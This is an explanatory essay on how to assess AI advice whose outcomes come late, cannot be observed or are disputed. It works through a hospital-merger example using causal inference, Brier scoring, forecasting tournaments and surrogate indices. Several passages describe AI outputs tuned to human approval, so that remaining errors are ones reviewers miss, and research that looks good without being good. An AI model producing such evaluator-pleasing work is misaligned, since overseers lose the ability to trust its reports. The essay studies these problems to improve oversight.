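# Judging AI advice and actions when outcomes come late, cannot be compared or are disputed

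## Why some AI outputs have no outcome to be judged by

People can check much of the work they give to AI systems soon after it arrives, for example by running a program's tests or putting a proof through a proof checker. Advice on business strategy, public policy or research directions is harder to check, and so is a long series of actions taken on someone's behalf. The fact that would show how well the system did, called the output's ground truth, may emerge years later or never. The assessor, meaning the person or body that must decide how far to trust a human or AI adviser, then turns to a stand-in such as an early measurement, a market price or a panel's verdict. How useful a stand-in is depends a good deal on why the ground truth is missing.

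Suppose a regional health authority runs two small hospitals about forty minutes apart by road and asks an AI system whether to merge them into one large hospital on one of the sites. The system recommends the merger. It forecasts fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes because a larger team would see more cases and could keep a specialist on duty all night. It supports this forecast with twenty pages of analysis. Nobody at the authority can find a mistake in the analysis, but that is weak evidence that there are none.

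### Results that come late

Any deaths that the merger prevents or causes will add up over years, so they are a delayed outcome. Someone will observe the result, but only after the authority has decided whether to rely on the advice.

The results can also change while the authority waits. A merger like this one closes an emergency department, and *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* (Ridha, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies of such closures. In one, heart attack deaths rose modestly where a closure added less than ten minutes to the journey, and the rise faded after three years, but the higher mortality persisted where the closure added more than thirty minutes. A second study found that the harm had gone after a year. Others found no rise in deaths, and one from England found lower mortality after a specialised, high-volume department opened. So an authority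 that saw more deaths after twelve months could not tell from those figures alone whether the rise was temporary or permanent.

### The option nobody tried

Even after a long wait, an outcome may not show whether a decision worked. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (2021) tracked deaths among patients at rural hospitals that merged. In the years before the merger, between 7.8% and 10.9% of heart attack stays ended in death. The figure was 6.3% one year after the merger and 4.3% five years after, though the five-year figure comes from a different set of hospitals. A hospital board could easily read these figures as a sign of success. Deaths from heart failure, stroke and pneumonia fell steadily over the same period at both the merged hospitals and the comparison hospitals, so a board that looked only at its own before-and-after figures for those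 conditions would have credited the merger with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere.

What the board lacks is the counterfactual baseline, meaning what would have happened under the option it did not choose. Statisticians have a compact notation for this. Let Y be the number of residents who die of a heart attack or stroke in the ten years after the decision. Y(1) is that number if the authority merges the hospitals, and Y(0) is the number if it keeps both. The effect of the merger on this region is the difference:

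Y(1) − Y(0)

Suppose the authority merges and eventually counts 900 deaths, which is Y(1). If Y(0) would have been 960, the merger saved 60 lives; if Y(0) would have been 870, it caused 30 additional deaths. The region's records would show the same 900 deaths in either case. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit, which here is the region over those ten years.

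Holland describes two ways round the problem. The first relies on things staying the same. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure that the switch lit the room, because the room was dark a moment ago and nothing else seems to have changed. The second estimates an average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. Researchers expose some units to the treatment and others to the alternative, then estimate the average of Y(1) from the first group and the average of Y(0) from the second. Both ways rely on assumptions that nobody can fully test. Too much else changes in a region over ten years for the first to work, so the authority would have to rely on averages, and the averages for hospital mergers help little. A 2022 systematic review, *Impact of hospital mergers*, covers four studies of heart attack mortality, and only one of them found a statistically significant change, a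 rise at the acquiring hospital.

The gap is just as much of a problem when the authority rejects the advice. The authority then observes Y(0), and the adviser can still claim that the merger would have done better. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models this as a contest between a decision-maker, whose choices produce visible results, and an adviser, whose rejected proposals produce none. If each picks whatever looks best on the information they have, the observed data cannot show whether following the adviser would have led to a better result.

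### Results that people judge differently

Now suppose the authority somehow learned both terms, and that the merger had prevented 60 deaths while adding forty minutes to the emergency journey of several thousand people. Residents could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the merger had succeeded. This is a contested outcome: people observe the result, and informed people judge it differently, because they hold different values or because they would measure it differently. (A count of deaths in hospital, for instance, leaves out anyone who dies on the road.)

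Surveys suggest that patients disagree widely about how to weigh survival against travel. *Preference between medical outcomes and travel times* cites a study in which people imagined needing surgery for pancreatic cancer, with a 3% risk of death at a regional hospital and 6% at the local one. Only 55% chose the regional hospital. In a study of surgery for a weakened artery in the abdomen, 91% preferred the regional hospital when the risk was 2% there and 3% locally. According to the systematic review *Are patients willing to accept longer travel times to decrease their risk*, a tenth of the people in the cancer study stayed with the local hospital even at a stated mortality of 100%. That answer may reflect the questionnaire more than anyone's wishes, and all of these choices were imaginary. Even so, the split in the cancer study is too wide to be explained by a few confused respondents,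 and better data on deaths would not resolve it.

### No way back

A closed hospital does not reopen. Its staff take other jobs, and the authority sells the building. Irreversibility makes each of the three difficulties above more serious, though unlike them it does not hide any result. An authority that could reverse its decision would be less troubled by the delay, because it could act on the first bad signs. It could also run the merged hospital for two years, then split it again and see at least roughly how the other option worked. Residents who lost the argument could hope to win it later, when opinion or the population had changed.

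Rittel and Webber (1973) described this combination in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*. They argued that problems of social policy differ in kind from those of science and engineering, and called them "wicked", as opposed to "tame" problems such as solving an equation or a chess puzzle. A solution to a wicked problem has no immediate or final test, because its consequences keep spreading indefinitely and later ones may outweigh the earlier benefits. It also cannot be tried out first. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then take it away, so every attempt has lasting consequences. They also held that policies cannot be meaningfully correct or false, because a plural society has "nothing like the undisputable public good".

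That last claim does not hold for everything a policy adviser produces. The recommendation "Merge the hospitals" may be neither true nor false, but the forecast that ambulances will take under fifty minutes from the far villages is either true or false. The account fits the recommendation as a whole much better than parts such as this forecast.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The outputs discussed so far are hard to judge because the result is late, invisible or disputed. An output can also be hard to judge because of limits in the people judging it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how well people can evaluate them. The paper is about AI agents that do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, but its terms apply to advice of any kind.

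A crisp task, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, so someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Fuzziness alone need not cause much harm. People find it hard to specify what makes something a picture of a bus, for example, but they recognise buses very well. The harm comes from hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not cancel out the errors, because they lean in the same direction.

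Whether these terms apply to a task is a separate question from whether its outcome is missing. A forecast of next decade's heart attack deaths in the region is crisp, but the assessor still has to wait ten years to score it. Anyone who attended a public meeting can judge a summary of it the same evening, even though the task is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues take the distinction between crisp and fuzzy from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. He combined fuzziness with missing outcomes in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he described ambiguous tasks whose ground truth is "out there somewhere" while people have to make do with proxies. The merger recommendation is fuzzy, its outcome is late and partly invisible, and there is a fair chance that it is also hard to supervise.

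Flawed judgement may matter more in AI advisers than in human ones, even though human experts have always made errors that their colleagues missed. Physicists believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science recovered by iteration, in which people built on the wrong idea, saw it fail and revised it. Iteration works better where tests are easy, as in physics, than where they are hard, as in psychology. It needs failures that people can see and survive, and an irreversible decision with a late result produces few of those. Besides the problem of correlated evidence, which the same paper raises, training adds a difficulty specific to AI. Developers train systems on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers do not notice. The twenty pages on the merger may be persuasive partly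 for that reason.

### What scoring looks like when the outcome arrives

It helps to see what an assessor can do when nothing is missing. Meteorologists worked this out early, because the weather settles their forecasts every day. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to "play the system" by announcing something other than what they believed. He proposed the squared error. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the penalty is

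(p − x)²

and lower is better. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own scale runs from 0 to 2; the version with a single term, now common for yes-or-no questions, runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose an adviser estimates a 70% chance that the merged hospital will see most emergency patients within four hours by the end of its first year. If it reports 0.7, its penalty, the squared error, is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 1, the penalty is 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, so the expected penalty is 0.30. If it hedges and reports 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 either way. In general, an adviser that estimates the chance as q and reports p has an expected penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

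A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. An assessor can then rank forecasters by their average scores. In Brier's own example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the two-sided scale, while someone who knew only that it rained on three days in ten, and said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations, since some things are easier to predict than others. This warning applies with some force to AI systems.

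A record of this kind is very useful for assurance, which means giving people good grounds to rely on a system. An assessor who has thousands of scored forecasts can trust the forecaster without following its reasoning, even if the forecaster is much cleverer than the assessor. The merger recommendation cannot be assessed this way. The formula needs a value for x, which for ten-year deaths will take ten years to arrive. The recommendation itself has no x, because one of the two histories never happens and residents disagree about how to value the other. The authority therefore has to judge the reasons, which it is least able to do when the adviser knows more than its staff.

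### A good decision and a good result

Even when a result arrives, people tend to draw too much from it. A decision that was good given the information available at the time can still turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge decisions separately from their outcomes. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Of the eight students the researchers asked afterwards, seven said outcomes should not count, but all seven had shown the bias.

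The finding from twenty students has held up in a larger study. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses in advance, then repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, showing each person only one ending. The gap between the ratings was large, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and it was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

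In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people judged a man who chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have paid. The health authority would like to know how the untried option would have turned out, but that knowledge can also distort a verdict.

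Outcomes can still serve as evidence, and Baron and Hershey accept two uses for them. First, when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some sign of a bad decision. Assessors of an AI system are often in that position because they cannot see everything that went into its answer. Second, results can correct beliefs about probabilities, but only over a series of similar decisions, such as ten thousand rain forecasts. The authority will merge these two hospitals only once, and if deaths then rise, it will probably lower its opinion of the adviser more than a single result can justify.

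## Splitting advice into what can be scored now, later or never

The health authority cannot score the recommendation to merge its hospitals, but it can score many of the statements that support it. The twenty pages contain figures about last year, forecasts for the next few years, comparisons with a future that will never happen, and opinions about what residents ought to put first. Once the authority has separated these, it can see what it can test before deciding and how much it has to take on trust.

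### Sorting the claims

The assessor starts by writing out every claim as a separate sentence. Military forecasting offers a precedent. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined how well writers of the 1990s had foreseen the weapons of 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources and dropped any that were too vague to judge, such as "growing role of information". They also rewrote hedged statements as definite ones, so a claim that a technology was possible if research went well became a claim that it would exist by 2020. An authority that can still question its adviser can do better by asking the adviser to replace each "may" with a probability.

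Each claim then gets one of five labels. Suppose the memo on the merger yields 20 claims.

| Label | Claims | Example | When the authority can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | 6 | The two hospitals together admitted 410 heart attack patients last year. | Before it decides |
| Checkable by a date | 5 | The number of residents over 75 will rise by at least 8% within three years. | On that date, whatever it decides |
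| Checkable only if the option is chosen | 4 | The merged hospital will see most emergency patients within four hours by the end of its first year. | After a merger, if there is one |
| Never checkable | 3 | The merger will prevent 60 deaths over ten years, compared with keeping both hospitals. | Never |
| Value judgement | 2 | The gain in survival is worth the longer journeys. | Never, because there is no fact to score it against |

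Small changes in wording can move a claim from one row to another. If the authority merges, a forecast of 900 deaths in the ten years after the merger can be checked. Checking a claim that the merger will prevent 60 deaths would also require knowing how many people would have died without it, which can't be observed.

The next step is to write resolution rules, which define what will count as the claim coming true. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) describe a "clairvoyance test" for these rules, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. The four-hour claim fails because it doesn't specify whether the clock starts when the ambulance arrives or when a nurse registers the patient, whether "most" means anything over half, or whose records settle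 the matter. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an essay from a grant-making foundation, adds that even a precise long-range forecast may become uncheckable if the agency that measures something today stops measuring it reliably. A rule for a ten-year claim therefore needs a backup source.

The adviser then gives each unresolved claim a probability, and the authority files the probabilities and the rules, with the date, before it acts. Probabilities for rare events need a fine scale. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, forecasters could answer only in steps of 0.1, and 65% of their answers were zero.

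Written probabilities also allow one test that needs no outcome at all. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a serious breakdown in the night rota at 5% a year. If that risk stays constant, its ten-year figure should be about 40%. If it gives 10% instead, it needs to explain why the risk falls or correct one of the numbers.

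The authority then scores each claim that resolves. If the adviser gave its five dated claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and all but the last came true, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36. Their average is 0.108, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. The four claims about the merged hospital need more care, because the adviser's forecasts affect whether anyone ever scores those claims.

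### How much the scores cover

The authority has scored 6 of the 20 claims on the day it decides. If it rejects the merger, it can eventually score 11. If it merges, it can score 15, though one of those may be the ten-year count of deaths. Five claims stay unscored whichever it chooses.

Fifteen of the 20 claims can be scored now or later, but the recommendation depends more on some claims than on others. Suppose the authority marks the claims that would overturn the recommendation if they were false, and finds seven. One, that each hospital sees too few cases to justify its own night specialist, can be checked now. Another, that the new hospital will recruit enough specialists, can be checked only after a merger. The other five, which are the three comparisons with keeping both hospitals and the two value judgements, can never be checked. The authority can therefore check only one of the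 seven before it decides, and at most one more afterwards. The adviser could get all 15 scoreable claims right and still be wrong to recommend the merger.

An overall percentage would hide this and be easy to inflate. An adviser that gets 4 of 20 claims wrong is 80% accurate. If it adds ten correct figures from last year's annual report, its accuracy rises to 87%, but its advice is no more useful. So the authority should report the score for each label separately, and someone other than the adviser should draw up the list of claims.

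The list also contains only what the adviser chose to write. Kott and Perconti call the same gap a profound limitation of their own study, because they graded the technologies that writers had predicted and did not count those that arrived without being predicted. A memo loses no points for failing to mention a video link through which one night specialist could cover both hospitals.

The sorting is still worth doing, because only the six claims that can be checked now can give the authority evidence for changing its mind before it commits. If an adviser misreports last year's admissions, the authority also has good reason to doubt the adviser's other claims.

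### A tournament on live business projects

Claims that can be checked by a set date suit a prospective test, in which forecasters record their judgements before the outcome exists. This is particularly important for AI systems, because a model's training data may contain the answers to older questions. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, draft, February 2026) reports such a test of business judgement. The test used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training data ended. A GPT-5 model condensed each project's page to about 500 words, leaving out the name, the money raised so far and the comments.

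Nineteen models then compared every project with every other, once in each order, which made 870 comparisons per model. Each time, the model wrote an analysis and picked the project it predicted would raise more money. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 managers. Three investors also ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera. They were students or recent graduates of an MBA programme, with experience in fields such as venture capital. The evaluations all finished between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers posted the predictions online before anyone knew the results.

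The main measure was the rank correlation between the predicted order and the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random orderings. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put 79% of pairs in the right order, against 67% for the best investor and 56% for the managers.

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between the best model and the managers (p = 0.001). The evidence for a gap between the model and the best investor is weaker (p = 0.063), because the 870 comparisons rest on only 30 outcomes. The figure of 0.74 is also the highest of nineteen, so luck probably contributed to it. When Csaszar and colleagues ran the models on 26 further projects, the correlations were somewhat lower, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models stayed near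 the top. The summaries may also have helped the models a little, since a model wrote them.

The result also depended on the measure. The best investor easily beat the managers on rank correlation, but the managers' top five picks raised 85% of what the best possible five would have raised, while the investor's top five raised 50%. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so an investor would care mostly about finding the few big successes.

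This is good evidence that models can judge which of two ventures the public will back. It is much weaker evidence about advice, because the tournament had none of the features that make advice hard to score. All 30 campaigns ran regardless of the forecasts, so no result was missing. They ended within weeks, and nobody disputed the measure, which was money raised. Nobody acted on the predictions. A business adviser would also have to say whether an investment would pay off, what the founders should change, and whether some other project was better than all 30. The tournament's predictions are like the five claims in the hospital memo that can be checked by a date. Csaszar himself does not say that strategy has had its "chess moment", according to *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026).

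### AI forecasters in late 2026

The models in that tournament are already old. By late 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters still led by 0.017 points of Brier score, and the institute expected AI systems to catch up around November 2026. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, although the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024.

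Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus are similar. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 they won by 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led the platform's separate Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that AI agents held five of the top ten places.

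Critics doubt that these questions resemble the ones clients ask. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites ForecastBench questions such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which can be answered from a climate database. It argues that decision-makers bring new geopolitical scenarios and problems with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this objection, but the objection is fair for a memo like the hospital one. ForecastBench also takes some questions from prediction markets and supplies the market price. Dominus (2026) argues in *The Copier Line* that a good score on those questions may owe a lot to that price. None of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten it, and the superforecasters had not beaten it either.

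AI systems are worse at forecasting the questions that advice depends on. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A conditional question asks what will happen if someone takes a particular step, and the hospital memo's four claims about the merged hospital are conditional in this way. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI systems were improving on such questions but were still behind top superforecasters. Both people and AI systems have also forecast AI progress badly. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one.

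### From short forecasts to long ones

ForecastBench ranks AI systems about 50 days after they submit their forecasts. Most of their track record is therefore about the near future, while the health authority wants to know about the next ten years.

Evidence on forecasts that long is scarce because researchers have to wait years for the outcomes. Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to forecast slow changes. Both groups estimated which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated which national borders would change.

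The lines that the researchers fitted to the results give rough averages. For people without special expertise, the average penalty on nuclear weapons rose from about 0.04 at 5 years to 0.08 at 25. On borders it rose from about 0.055 to 0.155, two and a half times as fast. Part of the rise comes from the questions rather than the forecasters, because more borders change in 25 years than in 5, so there is more to get wrong. An assessor who had seen only the five-year scores, which were similar for the two topics, would have had little reason to expect such different results two decades later.

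Specialists on nuclear weapons did clearly better than the others on their subject, with an average penalty of 0.034 against 0.057, but specialists on border disputes had no advantage on theirs. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that nuclear proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider may miss important facts. Tetlock and colleagues note that accuracy fell faster on the topic where expertise gave no advantage at short range. If that held generally, an assessor could learn something about an adviser's long-range forecasts by checking whether its short-range ones beat a well-informed amateur's. But the pattern comes from only two topics and a few dozen people.

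Studies seem to disagree widely about how accurate technology forecasts are. Kott and Perconti asked ten senior army technologists to grade the 81 statements about 2020, and average accuracy was 0.76. They also cite Fye and colleagues (2013), who found that 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% at eleven years or more.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if the technology existed by 2020 in any technologically developed country, even as a tested prototype. A forecast could easily pass the second test and fail the first. Kott and Perconti also don't compare the 0.76 with what a simple guess would have scored, so it is hard to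 say how much skill it reflects.

Scores also varied by subject, averaging 0.87 for statements about sensing, computing and communication and 0.65 for statements about weapons, armour and vehicles. A study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, which Kott and Perconti also cite, found that about 80% were correct for computers and communication and fewer than half were correct in other fields. The study attributes this difference to computing already being on a steady trend in 1967. A forecast of the number of residents over 75 rests on a similar trend, unlike a forecast of how two medical teams will work together after a merger.

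So a good short-range record justifies some long-range trust where a steady trend drives the outcome, and rather little elsewhere. Assessors can shorten the wait a bit by scoring long forecasts in stages. In 1997, Tetlock's forecasters estimated the risk of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, and the first two forecasts have resolved. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), experts named how to validate forecasts that are still partly open among the top research priorities.

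### How many decisions a track record needs

Suppose the authority could learn, after each decision, whether the adviser had picked the better of two options. An adviser that tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. One that was right 60% of the time would be well worth having, but telling the two apart would take surprisingly many decisions.

After n decisions, a coin-tosser's observed hit rate varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Under the usual two-sided 5% test, the authority concludes that the adviser is better than a coin only if its hit rate is above

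0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.5 + 0.98/√n

An adviser whose true rate is 0.6 has an observed rate that varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4)/√n, or 0.49/√n. For it to pass the test 80% of the time, which is the usual standard for statistical power, the threshold has to lie 0.84 standard deviations below 0.6, at

0.6 − 0.84 × 0.49/√n = 0.6 − 0.412/√n

Setting the two expressions equal gives √n = (0.98 + 0.412)/0.1 = 13.92, so n is about 194 decisions. An adviser that was right 70% of the time would need 47. If we instead compare a new adviser that is right 60% of the time with an old one that is right 50% of the time, and each has faced its own set of decisions, we need about 388 decisions from each to show that the new one is better.

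An authority that makes four decisions of this size a year would need almost fifty years to collect 194. Fifty authorities could collect them in one year if they pooled their records, but they would then have to wait for the outcomes. The calculation is also valid only if the decisions are independent. If a national shortage of nurses harms thirty mergers at once, those thirty results provide little more evidence than one.

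By the time the results come in, the AI adviser will have changed. Developers replace their models within months, and forecasting companies adjust the systems they build around those models even more often. One version's record is evidence about the next only if the two behave alike, and models in the same family may not. In the Kickstarter tournament, the smallest GPT-5 model's rankings correlated only 0.44 to 0.65 with those of the other GPT-5 models, and it did substantially worse. The two Gemini models' results also differed greatly from each other.

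Splitting the advice gives the authority more results to score. If each memo makes 15 claims that eventually resolve, 13 memos make 195. Claims from the same memo share assumptions, so they provide less evidence than 195 independent results would, but such a record can at least build up while a model is still in use. The record measures how well the adviser forecasts claims of this kind, and the authority still has to judge how far that carries over to the five claims it cannot score.

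### Outcomes nobody should wait for

Some claims can be tested directly only by an event that everyone wants to avoid. For example, the adviser might also assure the authority that one night team could handle a coach crash while the stroke ward is full, which could be tested directly only if such a crash happened.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". It argues that feedback on a decision is often either direct or safe, but not both. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but a patient may die. Testing the drug in a petri dish harms nobody, but the results may not match what happens in a human body.

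For some tasks, developers can find a reasonable compromise between direct scoring and safe scoring. A developer that wants an AI system to make money can score it first on a simulated trading account, then on a real one and finally on the value of a company. Each step is more direct and riskier than the one before, but the developer can usually survive a loss at any of them. Alignment research may lack steps like these. Nobody could release a dangerous superintelligent system and correct the method after a catastrophe. Scoring the research on whether it looks good to human readers is safer, but it encourages research that looks good without being good.

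How serious this is depends partly on whether AI capabilities advance gradually. If each generation of systems is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can test their methods on systems too weak to do great harm and expect most of the lessons to carry over. If capabilities jump suddenly, researchers may learn that a method has failed only when it is too late to correct it.

A more hopeful reply is that much of what is hard to check now will be easier to check later. A strategy memo that nobody can evaluate today will be much easier to evaluate in six months, when some of its predictions have come true and others have not. Developers could collect far more evidence of this kind than they do, for instance by using their systems to ask users after six weeks which suggestions worked.

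The reply is right about much ordinary advice. In the hospital memo, it covers the five claims with dates and, if the merger goes ahead, the four about the merged hospital. It does not cover comparisons with the option nobody took, and it helps little with questions that experts still dispute years later, such as whether a research programme in AI alignment was a good idea. It also assumes that the assessor can still use the evidence when it arrives. The forecasts about the merged hospital's first year can be checked on time, but by then the authority will have sold the other building.

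## Using early measurements in place of late outcomes

The health authority will not know for ten years how many deaths the merger prevented or caused, but it will know within months how long patients wait for treatment. Medical researchers are often in this position. They can measure tumours in a cancer trial, or the virus in patients' blood in an AIDS trial, long before they can count deaths. An early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. A surrogate can mislead even if it has always been correlated with the outcome.

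### From one surrogate to an index

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. A measurement is a valid surrogate if, among patients with the same measurement, knowing who had the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome. For example, if tumour size at six months is a valid surrogate for survival, two patients with tumours of the same size at that point have the same survival prospects, whether or not they took the drug. This would hold most simply if the drug affected survival only by shrinking the tumour. If the drug also damaged the heart, tumour size would not be a valid surrogate.

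Few single measurements plausibly meet this standard. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes how statisticians came to combine several measurements, partly because a treatment may work in several ways and partly because any one measurement is noisy. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method for evaluating policies such as job training.

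The method needs two sets of data. The past data contain the early measurements and the late outcome, but need not show who received the treatment. The new experiment shows who received the treatment and what the early measurements were, but its late outcome does not exist yet. From the past data, the analyst estimates the average late outcome Y for people with early measurements S and starting characteristics X, such as age:

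μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

This prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst then works it out for everyone in the new experiment and compares the two groups:

estimated effect = average μ(S, X) among the treated − average μ(S, X) among the untreated

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training experiment in California. Employment over the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error, which measures statistical uncertainty, was 35% smaller than when they used the nine-year outcome. An index of early measurements can give a more precise estimate than the real outcome because it leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the treatment.

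The estimate is right only under three assumptions. One is that the treatment is unconfounded, meaning that no hidden factor influences both who gets it and how they later fare. Random assignment guarantees this. The assumption may fail in a comparison of merged and unmerged hospitals, because struggling hospitals may be more likely to choose to merge.

Another assumption is surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of early measurements. The last is comparability, which requires the same early results to lead to the same late outcomes in the new experiment as they did in the past data. If hospitals used to shorten waits by hiring surgeons and now do it by removing patients from the list, a short wait no longer predicts the same late outcomes.

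Surrogacy requires that the treatment have no effect on the late outcome that bypasses the early measurements. Hung and Chen (2026) explain in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that the method cannot detect such an effect, because neither dataset records both the treatment and the late outcome. More data of the same kind would therefore not show whether surrogacy holds.

### A shorter wait and more deaths

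Suppose the authority has records of earlier schemes that shortened the wait for heart treatment, and that each 10-day cut went with 2 fewer deaths a year. The merger would cut the wait by 20 days, so the index predicts this change in yearly deaths:

(20 ÷ 10) × (−2) = −4

None of the earlier schemes closed a hospital, though. The merger does, and the longer ambulance journeys add 6 deaths a year. The true effect is

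−4 + 6 = +2

The merger shortens waits, and shorter waits are associated with fewer deaths, yet the merger causes two more deaths a year. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The prediction of fewer deaths fails, even with accurate records and correct arithmetic, because the merger also affects deaths in a way that waiting times do not capture.

The authority could add ambulance times to the index, but that would help only if some past schemes had lengthened journeys. Otherwise the authority cannot use the records to estimate the effect of an extra forty minutes. Someone also has to think of including ambulances, and an adviser that left them out of its memo will probably leave them out of its list of early measurements.

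If the longer journeys added only 3 deaths, the true effect would be 1 fewer death a year. The index would overstate the benefit fourfold but still point to the better option. Yang and colleagues prove that an index is good enough for choosing between options if it gets the sign of each effect right, even if it gets the size wrong. So the authority can ask whether everything the index leaves out could plausibly add 4 deaths a year, which is easier to answer than how many deaths the merger will cause.

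The paradox can also arise when a treatment works entirely through the early measurement. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service. People with a lot of free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so past data exaggerate how much extra viewing improves retention. Now suppose a new home page leads 1,000 loyal subscribers to watch two hours more a week and 1,000 wavering ones to watch half an hour less. Average viewing rises by 45 minutes a week, but 30 of the wavering subscribers cancel.

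Past data can also mislead when one investment leads to others. Hospitals that shortened their waits may then have attracted money for new scanners, and an index built on their data would count the lives saved by the scanners as an effect of shorter waits. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that such an index tends to overstate the effect of a new treatment. Marking every prediction down by a standard amount would not fix this, because the error does not always run in the same direction. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate estimates with the real results of nine long-run trials in development economics and found that the estimates were too low on average.

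### How surrogates have performed

The largest test comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an index built on the first 14 days of an experiment would have led to the same conclusions as the results after 63 days. It covers 200 experiments on the company's recommendation algorithms, which together compared 1,098 new versions with the existing one.

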